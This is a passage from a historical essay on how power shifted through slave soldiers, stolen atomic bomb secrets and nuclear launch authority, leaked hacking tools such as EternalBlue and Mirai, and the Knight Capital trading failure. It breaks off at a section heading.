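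As evidence, McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge, who found that coups are less likely during wars, and Arbatli and Arbatli, who found the same for international crises. Both findings fit the model, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as that soldiers at the front have fewer chances to plot. Nobody has a good direct measure of how far a ruler and a general disagree about an enemy.

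Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it may have little reason to fight for the old one. This weakens the argument from dangerous enemies when soldiers expect the enemy to keep them on. In Tunisia in 2011, the army chief refused to help put down the protests, and the president fled.

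The events of 1250 fit McMahon and Slantchev's argument fairly well. The mamluks accepted Turanshah while the crusaders were advancing, and killed him a few weeks after Louis was captured, although the crusaders still held Damietta. El-Merheb thinks that Louis's captivity helped Turanshah strengthen his position, but also gave the mamluks an opportunity to kill him and pose as Egypt's protectors. Something similar happened in 1260. Sultan Qutuz, a former mamluk of Aybak's, made an uneasy alliance with the Bahriyya against the Mongols. They won the battle of Ayn Jalut, and on the way back to Cairo a group of emirs including Baybars murdered Qutuz.

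The conspiracy of 1220 doesn't fit, because al-Kamil's emirs plotted against him just after the crusaders had taken Damietta. Qutuz's killers also had other motives, since he had murdered the Bahriyya's former commander and had not given some emirs the governorships he had promised them.

### How long rulers lasted

If slave soldiers were dangerous to their masters, rulers who relied on them should have lost their thrones sooner. The political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney compared how long monarchs reigned in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500, treating long reigns as a sign of political stability. They found that reigns were similar in length in the eighth century. From some time in the tenth century, European kings began to reign longer than Muslim rulers, partly because they became less likely to be overthrown.

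Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how each side recruited its soldiers. Charlemagne could not raise enough tax to pay an army, so he required landholders to supply troops. This produced great landowners with their own men and money, and kings had to bargain with them. In Blaydes and Chaney's view, these limits on kings made their rule more stable. A sultan depended on imported mamluks instead, so he did not need to bargain with local notables, who never became strong enough to restrain him or share responsibility for his rule.

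The difference in reigns is easier to accept than the explanation for it. The economic historian Mark Koyama, who admires the study, discussed historians' likely objections in *Feudalism as a Contested Concept*, published by Broadstreet in 2025. Many medievalists reject the word "feudalism" because scholars have applied it to societies with almost nothing in common. Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that the classic picture of lords granting vassals land in return for service owed more to later lawyers than to medieval practice. Koyama still finds the concept useful if scholars define it carefully.

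The dates are more of a problem. Rulers began relying on levies long before Charlemagne. Blaydes and Chaney also give a role to armoured knights fighting with lances on horseback, but Koyama dates this style of fighting to the late eleventh or early twelfth century, after reigns had begun to diverge. The two regions also differed in ways other than their armies, including rules of succession and exposure to invasion from the steppe. Comparing two regions cannot easily separate these influences, so the study shows that Muslim rulers fell sooner, but not that mamluks were the reason.

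### A ruling group that fought within itself

Before the coup, relatives of the Ayyubid sultan ruled Damascus, Aleppo and smaller cities, and often fought him. After 1260 the mamluk sultans ruled Egypt and most of Syria from Cairo, so the region had fewer independent rulers.

Power within the new ruling group was much less settled. The Bahriyya's leader, Aqtay, died in 1254 trying to take power, and many of his men went into exile. In 1257 Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed, reportedly in his bath, after he planned to marry into another ruling family, and she was soon killed for it. Of the first thirteen sultans of the period up to 1382, only Baybars and Qalawun consolidated their power and escaped both overthrow and assassination. *Political Violence and Ideology in Mamluk Society* (Beaumont, 2004) quotes an older historian's judgment that rival emirs killed most mamluk sultans.

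The Mamluks survived as a group for more than two and a half centuries because they had taken over their own recruitment. Former slaves bought and trained the next generation of slaves, so no outside master could cut off the supply. Several sultans tried to leave the throne to their sons. Qalawun's descendants kept the title for most of the fourteenth century, but powerful emirs often ruled in their name. Each new sultan also needed soldiers loyal to him personally, so he bought his own. His heir then had to face those soldiers, as Turanshah had faced his father's.

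## The atomic bomb, its stolen secrets and the president's sole authority

An atomic bomb, unlike a mamluk, has no ambitions of its own. Its owners feared instead that other states would learn to build one, or that somebody on their own side would use it without permission. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one based on a stolen American design. The theft helped spread power among states. Inside the United States, the fear of unauthorised use concentrated power in the president, who was left with sole authority to order a nuclear attack.

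### What the spies gave Moscow

The first important leak happened before anyone had built an atomic bomb. In 1941 a British committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Enriched uranium contains an unusually large share of the rare isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. John Cairncross, a Briton spying for the Soviet Union, passed the report to Moscow, which received it almost as early as the Americans did, according to Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*.

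Moscow did nothing with the report at first. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that the German army was advancing on Moscow and that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap.

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. He and Ted Hall, another physicist there, warned Moscow that plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium, would not work in the simplest type of bomb. That type, the gun type, shoots one piece of material into another. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that the reaction would start too early and fizzle. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, so they had not known this.

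The American plutonium bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Fuchs described this bomb in detail for the Soviets. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, copied the design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

The US government also gave some information away itself. Three days after bombing Nagasaki, it published the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought the report showed other nations which approach to take. By then the world also knew that such a bomb would work.

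### How much time the theft saved

Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the spies had saved the project one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Burr (2009), drawing on Holloway's research, also puts the time saved at a year or two. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs alone saved six months to two years.

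The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon* reports a stronger claim by the physicist Frank Close, that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project. Close and the others can all be right, because a project can be based on a stolen design even if most of the time goes to other work.

The Soviet Union spent much of that time obtaining uranium and turning it into plutonium. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where to find enough ore. A Soviet team in occupied Germany discovered a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Later, problems with plutonium production shut a reactor down for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

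The Soviets also had to check the stolen information, since the Americans might have planted it. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all of it, and separate teams repeated the work to verify it. Kurchatov gained a reputation for scientific intuition partly because he had seen what the spies collected.

In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed the Soviet bomb as their achievement. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov insisted that Soviet physicists deserved the credit. Both groups had reputations to protect, but the physicists could point to some early work. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague had used a published paper to help calculate that ten kilograms of material might be enough for a bomb. Without the spies, the American monopoly would probably have lasted five or six years instead of four.

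### What the Americans expected

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators in November 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* found that people with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that his side controlled 97% of the world's known uranium and that Soviet industry was in ruins. Both facts did slow the Soviets down. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, so far more existed than anyone knew, and Stalin was willing to impoverish civilians to get a bomb.

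The CIA's estimates were little better. Its first, in October 1946, was that the Soviets might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the evidence that the agency's analysts discounted. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium was used to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which showed that the Soviets did not have enough ore.

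On 24 August 1949, the CIA repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviets exploded one five days later. On 3 September an American weather plane collected radioactive dust over the northern Pacific, and on 23 September President Harry Truman announced the test.

At first the test barely changed how many bombs each side had. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable ones by the end of 1951. If it held 5% of the world's bombs and the United States 95%, the effective number of holders was about 1.1.

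The political effects of the Soviet test were greater. Burr writes that it helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 U.S. government report that called for massive military spending, and made Stalin bolder about supporting North Korea's invasion of the South. Schweber and Wellerstein warn against tracing the whole Cold War to the test, because the United States and the Soviet Union had been hostile since 1917. Still, the United States could no longer count on being the only side with atomic bombs in a war.

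### How Truman took charge of the bomb

When American planes bombed Hiroshima, the president did not yet have sole authority over atomic weapons. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States needed British consent to use them. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, describes how Groves wrote the strike order and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved it, without Truman signing anything. Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference".

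The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that Truman understood what he was allowing. According to *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of his argument, Truman learned that Hiroshima was a city only on 8 August, two days after the attack, and had no warning about Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that Groves was not to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he didn't like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein thinks Truman feared he had lost control of the bomb.

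Documents from the time support Wellerstein's account of the order. His account of what Truman had understood beforehand is an inference, but it explains why Truman, after letting the first two attacks go ahead, suddenly claimed the right to decide on a third.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bombs in the custody of a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces could not use the bombs without custody of them, so they kept asking for it. Wellerstein (2025) describes a meeting in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, at which Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for custody of the whole stockpile. He argued that split custody could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers had to handle a weapon regularly to use it well. Truman answered that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and he turned Forrestal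 down two days later. The refusal is not in doubt, but the quotation comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who was arguing against Forrestal and may have recorded Truman's words selectively.

It was still unclear who could order an atomic attack. The secretary of the army had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might do so on their own initiative. In September 1948 a policy paper called NSC-30 gave the decision to the president. Congress had passed no law on the matter, although the White House claimed in 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorise an attack.

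Truman began to relax his control over the bombs during the Korean War. In 1951 he let the military take complete atomic bombs to Guam, though he never allowed it more than nine. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises Wellerstein's explanation that Truman was giving the military something in return for dismissing General Douglas MacArthur, a popular commander who had defied him. By the time Truman left office in January 1953, Britain had also tested a bomb. Three states now had power over nuclear weapons, and within the United States that power had moved from a group of wartime officials to the president.

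### Always and never

The owner of a nuclear arsenal wants its weapons to work whenever the right person orders their use, and never otherwise. These aims conflict. If only the president can order an attack, an enemy may prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines, but if many people can order one, any of them might make a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack has a 30% chance of preventing any given person who can order a launch from doing so, and that each such person has a 0.1% chance of wrongly ordering one during a crisis. The table shows the risks under three arrangements, assuming that what happens to one person does not affect the others.

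| Who can order a launch | Nobody can retaliate | Somebody launches wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 30% | 0.1% |
| Any one of seven people | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| Two people who must agree | 51% | 0.0001% |

In reality, one false radar warning could mislead all seven people at once, and one attack could silence several of them.

President Dwight Eisenhower accepted more risk of a wrongful launch to make retaliation more certain. By January 1961 the military had physical custody of about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons. Newer weapons also came with their nuclear cores sealed inside, so civilians could no longer keep the cores separately.

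Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. He approved the detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Burr (2001) explains that they applied only when there was no time or no way to reach the president, and only until communication was restored. A major assault on American forces abroad could be enough, even if the enemy used only conventional weapons, so an American general could start a nuclear war if Soviet tanks overran those forces in West Germany.

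Eisenhower knew that delegating approval for a nuclear strike was dangerous. He tightened the wording of the instructions several times and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. The public learned of them only in the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* says that presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson apparently kept them in force.

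Kennedy worried more about American weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft and missiles. The National Security Archive notes that he wondered whether American control over them "actually conformed to law". He stopped sending more until there were plans to fit them with locks. Engineers developed an electromechanical lock that kept a weapon from working until someone entered the right number. The Joint Chiefs objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

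Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes for the locks. They could stop a psychotic individual, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops during a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. He expected them to work well against individuals and to deter troops. An organised group that seized a weapon might still bypass the lock, unless engineers could make the weapon destroy itself when someone tried. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

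The locks could keep authority in Washington or let it pass down to a field unit, depending on who had the codes. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold them, and that in an emergency the president could release them to the American officer guarding the weapon. Releasing them would restore both the readiness and the danger that existed before the locks.

### Whether the bomb requires a powerful president

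Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" used the bomb as its most obvious example of an inherently political technology. Winner distinguished technologies that merely suit a certain kind of social order from those that require one. He thought the bomb was so deadly that any state owning one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, needed a centralised, rigid chain of command that kept out unpredictable influences. He added that democracies had to stop these habits from spreading to the rest of their politics.

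Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that control of the bomb had made American presidents stronger in everything to do with national security. Congress had paid for the Manhattan Project without most of its members knowing what it was, and Wills saw this as the model for later secret programmes.

Elaine Scarry argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and that states should eliminate them. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war also needs large numbers of soldiers willing to fight it. A president who can kill millions with the help of a few officers doesn't need Congress's approval or a large, willing army.

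Eisenhower's instructions support Scarry's point about Congress, which had no part in a decision that could have started a nuclear war. But the word "monarchy" fits less well, because several generals could have made that decision. The instructions also complicate Winner's argument. The chain of command was as rigid as he said, since the commanders received their authority from the president, but a weapon that must survive a surprise attack also gives rulers a reason to decentralise control.

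Other nuclear states have put different people at the top of the chain. In the Soviet Union, the Politburo, a committee of party leaders, could delegate authority to the military. In India, a political council led by the prime minister decides. The British prime minister leaves sealed letters on missile submarines that tell their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. These examples support Winner's claim that the bomb needs a strict chain of command, but not the idea that one person must have the final say. The American president's sole authority owed much to Truman's distrust of his own generals.

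Wills's broader claim, that the bomb made the presidency more powerful, is the hardest to test. According to Schweber and colleagues, Truman's new confidence after the first successful test in July 1945 showed in his dealings with the Soviets, but not with Congress. Congress also kept some influence. It passed the 1946 act, and a report by its atomic energy committee led Kennedy to stop sending weapons to allies. The presidency did grow during the Cold War, but the United States was also keeping a large peacetime army and fighting undeclared wars with conventional weapons. The bomb probably contributed, though nobody can say how much of the growth would have happened without it.

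### How the number of nuclear states stayed at nine

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, is part of the reason. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let international inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty is thus meant to keep power concentrated in a few countries by giving the others reasons to accept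 it.

Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they had less need for bombs of their own. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to abandon weapons programmes. Kennedy was warning of what might happen, partly to win support for a ban on nuclear tests. Many countries that could have built a bomb had no strong wish to. The treaty still helped them hold back, because inspections gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were doing the same.

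The most serious leak in this system began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to develop a bomb. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using parts from workshops and companies in several countries. Libya also got plans for a bomb. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

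Khan's customers found, as Stalin's scientists had, that designs were only a small part of the work. Libya had bomb plans and crates of equipment but never came close to a weapon. North Korea built one, but its first test used plutonium from its own reactor. Iran gained the most lasting benefit, building thousands of centrifuges based on the design Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

Power is very unequal even among the nine nuclear states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had 5,459 of the world's 12,241 warheads and the United States had 5,177. The effective number of holders was about 2.6, meaning that warheads were as concentrated as if about 2.6 states had equal arsenals. Warhead counts are a crude measure of power, because North Korea's 50 or so may be enough to deter an invasion, and a country gains little from its five-thousandth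 warhead. Within each nuclear state, a few people at most can order a nuclear attack, and in the United States the president still needs nobody else's consent.

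## Leaked hacking tools, EternalBlue and Mirai

Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of a bomb, but Soviet workers still had to find the uranium and turn it into plutonium. A stolen software weapon is already built. Copying it costs almost nothing, every copy is as good as the original, and it works for whoever runs it, as a leaked AI model would. Because the owner still has the original, they may not notice the theft.

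Many software weapons depend on an exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw in other software to break into a computer. Using an exploit can reveal it to others, because the code has to travel to the victim's network, where somebody may record it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of American tools a year before they leaked. Symantec's best guess was that the group had rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an American attack.

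Unlike a stolen horse or bomb design, an exploit can also stop working after the theft is discovered. If the maker of the flawed software learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a repair that protects every computer that installs it. A spy agency that finds a flaw must therefore choose between telling the maker, so that everyone can be protected, and keeping the flaw secret for its own attacks.

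### How EternalBlue got out

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret. It wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue and, according to the Washington Post, used the exploit for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Nobody has publicly proved who its members were or how they got the tools.

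In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of dozens more hacking tools. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* relays the Post's account, based on anonymous sources, that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that Microsoft usually credits whoever reports a flaw but named nobody this time.

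The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported alarm among security experts, and late that night Microsoft announced that it had already fixed the flaws. The NSA had lost exclusive control of EternalBlue, and its warning to Microsoft had destroyed much of the weapon's value. But anyone could now use it to attack the many computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

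### WannaCry and NotPetya

Less than a month later, WannaCry, a program that spread from 12 May, used EternalBlue to move through local networks and across the internet by itself (mnemonic, 2017). It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered it. The address turned out to be an off switch, and copies that could reach it stopped spreading.

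The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which North Korea denied. If they were right, a poor and isolated country had used an American hacking tool to disrupt hospitals in a nuclear-armed state. But the attack earned only about $140,000 in ransoms. Its creators also had very little control over where it spread, and it infected computers in China and Russia, two countries North Korea needed to keep on good terms with.

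NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through company networks using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it stole from infected machines. The passwords let it reach patched computers, so the leak was not the only cause of the damage. NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but paying didn't bring the files back. Britain and the United States attributed it to the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers. Russia denied responsibility.

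The attack was apparently aimed at Ukraine, but it crippled multinational companies with offices there, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug company Merck. It also hit Russian firms, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Rosneft switched to a backup system and kept producing oil. Perhaps the attackers had expected some damage at home and accepted it. But although they could choose where NotPetya started, they could not stop it from spreading, so they too had lost control of the NSA's weapon.

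Estimates of the harm from the two attacks vary in quality.

| Attack | Estimate | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | More than 200,000 victims in 150 countries | Europol announced it two days after the attack, without a published method |
| WannaCry | $4 billion in total costs | Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, calculated potential losses |
| WannaCry | £92 million for England's health service | The health department added up lost care and IT costs |
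| NotPetya | 12,500 machines in Ukraine, with infections in 64 other countries | Microsoft used first-day data from Windows computers |
| NotPetya | $10 billion in total damage | A White House official confirmed an internal assessment, without a published method |
| NotPetya | About $2 billion for Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain and Maersk | The companies reported their own losses |

The company figures are the most reliable for NotPetya, but they cover only four victims. The $10 billion total is plausible, since many other victims never published their losses, but nobody outside the government can check it. Microsoft's machine count is certainly too low for the whole attack, since Maersk's chairman later said that his company alone had reinstalled 45,000 personal computers.

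The danger lasted well beyond 2017 because the patch protected only the computers on which it was installed. In August 2018 a version of WannaCry halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips.

### Mirai's many owners

Nobody knows how many groups used EternalBlue. The evidence about Mirai is much better. Mirai is a program that takes over cheap internet devices, such as cameras and home routers, by trying common factory passwords. It joins them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled through a server. Mirai's operators used it mainly to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

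On 30 September 2016 Paras Jha, an American student, published Mirai's code on a hacker forum under a false name. He probably hoped that if many people had the code, his own copy wouldn't prove he had written it. He later pleaded guilty, along with two others, to creating Mirai. Unlike the NSA, he released his code deliberately, but he couldn't take it back either.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracks the botnet from July 2016 to February 2017. Infected devices looked for new victims by contacting internet addresses at random, so the researchers monitored 4.7 million addresses and recognised Mirai's messages by a quirk that almost never occurs by chance. They also collected 1,028 samples of the program, studied the infected devices and recorded the orders sent by control servers.

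The messages came from 55.4 million addresses, but home devices often change address, so one camera could appear many times. The team therefore counted the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour, and by this measure Mirai never exceeded about 600,000 devices. WannaCry counts based on addresses can be too high for the same reason, but they can also be too low, because an office with many infected computers may show up as a single address.

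Mirai infected over 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and had 200,000 to 300,000 in September. It briefly peaked at 600,000 in late November, after somebody added a way to infect another kind of router. By the end of February it was down to about 100,000. One network in Colombia had lost 98.5% of its infected devices, which suggests that the network's operator had cleaned them up.

To find out who controlled these devices, Antonakakis and colleagues extracted the names of control servers from the samples and traced which ones shared equipment. They found 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure with one another. The team cautioned that it could not prove each cluster had a separate operator, since one person can run two sets of servers. But Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 control servers the team observed, which is hard to explain if one group ran all the botnets.

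The relative sizes of the clusters are less certain. An infected device has to look up the name of its control server, so the team counted these lookups at one large American internet provider. On their busiest days, the five largest clusters had 61,440, 58,335, 36,378, 9,657 and 9,467 lookups. If we treat these counts as shares of power, the effective number of holders among the five is about 3.5. Each of the other 28 clusters was no larger than the fifth, so including them would raise the number to at most 17. The clusters peaked at different times, so neither figure describes any particular day. Before the release, one group had apparently run the whole botnet.

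That group's cluster had carried out the first famous attacks, including one on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, but two newer clusters overtook it in mid-October. On 21 October one of them attacked Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, and made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter hard to reach. The attacker also targeted PlayStation and other gaming services, so Antonakakis and colleagues think the aim was to disrupt games and the other websites were collateral damage.

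The other newer cluster made 616 attacks on Lonestar, a Liberian telephone company. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, later admitted attacking Lonestar with a Mirai botnet for money, and British investigators said a senior official at a rival company had hired him. A firm with no technical skill could now pay to have a competitor disrupted.

Jha's release spread this power widely because anyone could copy the code, but the supply of badly protected devices was finite. Mirai shut out rival programs when it took over a device, so one operator's gain was often another's loss. The code continued to spread after the first botnets shrank. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) reports an analysis of more than 32,000 samples. One person can produce many slightly different samples, so this figure doesn't show how many operators there were.

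### From a defence contractor to criminals

Governments also buy exploits from private companies, so a contractor's employee can leak them too. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris. Uren (2025) reported that Williams pleaded guilty to selling eight exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

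Williams had stolen the components over three years, and Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Prosecutors said he sold the tools for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* adds that his contracts with the broker included later payments for technical support. His employer still had its software but lost $35 million, since buyers of exploits pay largely for exclusive control. A judge sentenced him in February 2026, and CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury also sanctioned the broker, but neither the sentence nor the sanctions could recover the copies.

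A week later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described another set of tools that had changed hands, a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running software released between 2019 and 2023. In February 2025, Google's researchers saw a customer of a commercial surveillance company use parts of the kit. That summer, suspected Russian spies used the same framework against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the complete kit on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

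*Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) says that the kit came from a defence contractor and links it directly to Williams. Google's researchers said only that it was unclear how the kit had spread, and the Justice Department's announcement does not mention Coruna. The link would explain how such a sophisticated kit reached Russian spies, but the public evidence for that route is incomplete.

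Whatever its origin, Coruna gave ordinary criminals the kind of phone access that governments had previously paid a great deal for. Smalley reports that criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices. A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, became public in March 2026. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes attackers using it through compromised Ukrainian news and government websites.

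The security firm iVerify found that about three quarters of the phone infections it detected in 2026 came from criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. Its free checks found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans. In 2024 it had found 2.5 per 1,000, but many of the people who checked their phones then had particular reasons to suspect spyware, so the fall does not show that phones became safer.

Criminals have also found a cheap way to reach victims. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online advertisements leading to pages that could infect an iPhone as soon as they loaded, using exploits the operators had not written. Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries.

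### Whether large software companies gained power

In all these cases, power first moved from a few skilled owners to weaker states, criminals and people who could pay the criminals. Many also argue that large software companies gained in the end, because only they can patch the flaws and monitor enough computers to see the attacks.

EternalBlue gives this argument some support. Once the NSA lost its secret, it needed Microsoft to patch the flaw. During the WannaCry attack, Microsoft also released a free patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting for ordinary customers in 2014. No government could have done this for the millions of people still using XP. Mirai created a similar dependence. Krebs's website went offline after the company protecting it for free withdrew, and it came back under the protection of Google, whose network was large enough to absorb the attacks.

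But Microsoft already had the power to patch Windows before the leak. The leak made this power more valuable without giving Microsoft a larger share of the market, and there is no good evidence that it made the software industry more concentrated. It also gave the company little influence over governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws to software makers instead of keeping them. The White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose in November 2017, but they still let agencies keep some flaws secret.

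The power to patch devices is also uneven. Antonakakis and colleagues note that a few companies control the most important software on phones and desktop computers, while cameras and routers come from many manufacturers that often neglected security. After a version of Mirai caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, the company could quickly repair its customers' routers through automatic updates. Many other infected devices could not update automatically, so no large company gained control over them.

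Even Apple, which controls both the iPhone and its software, depends on people installing updates. Coruna did not work on the latest version of iOS when Google described it, yet criminals kept using it for months. iVerify found about a third fewer infections per scan on company phones than on consumers' phones, which it credited to employers enforcing updates and taking other security measures. iVerify sells phone security, and the two groups of users differ in other ways, but the result fits what happened with WannaCry.

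The claim about monitoring is even weaker. Apple sends warnings to people it believes are targets of sophisticated spyware. In *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone*, Starks (2026) reports that iVerify saw no case in which Apple had warned the owner of a phone infected by Coruna or DarkSword. iVerify suggested that Apple may be focusing too much on governments and well-known spyware companies, even though criminals now had equally powerful tools.

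## Knight Capital's runaway trading program

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, malfunctioned and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Unlike EternalBlue, which anyone with a copy could use, the program no longer worked properly for anyone. Nobody had stolen it, and it had no aims of its own. The program gained nothing from Knight's loss, but the firm's rivals took over its place in the market. One merged with Knight within a year, and another bought the merged company in 2017.

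### What Knight did

A market maker offers to buy shares from sellers and to sell shares to buyers. It might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell at $10.02, earning two cents if it quickly finds a customer on each side. It trades with its own money, so it loses if the price falls before it can sell. According to Knight Capital Group's annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*), automated models did the vast majority of the firm's market making.

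Most of Knight's trades were for ordinary investors, whose orders rarely reached the New York Stock Exchange. Their brokers sent the orders to Knight or one of its main competitors, which Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) named as Citadel, Citigroup and UBS. Knight paid the brokers for these orders, but a broker who lost confidence in Knight could switch to a competitor the same day.

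Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Six weeks before the accident, its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Congress that the firm handled about 4 million trades a day and that its data centres were among the most reliable in the industry (Joyce, 2012, *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*).

### Forty-five minutes

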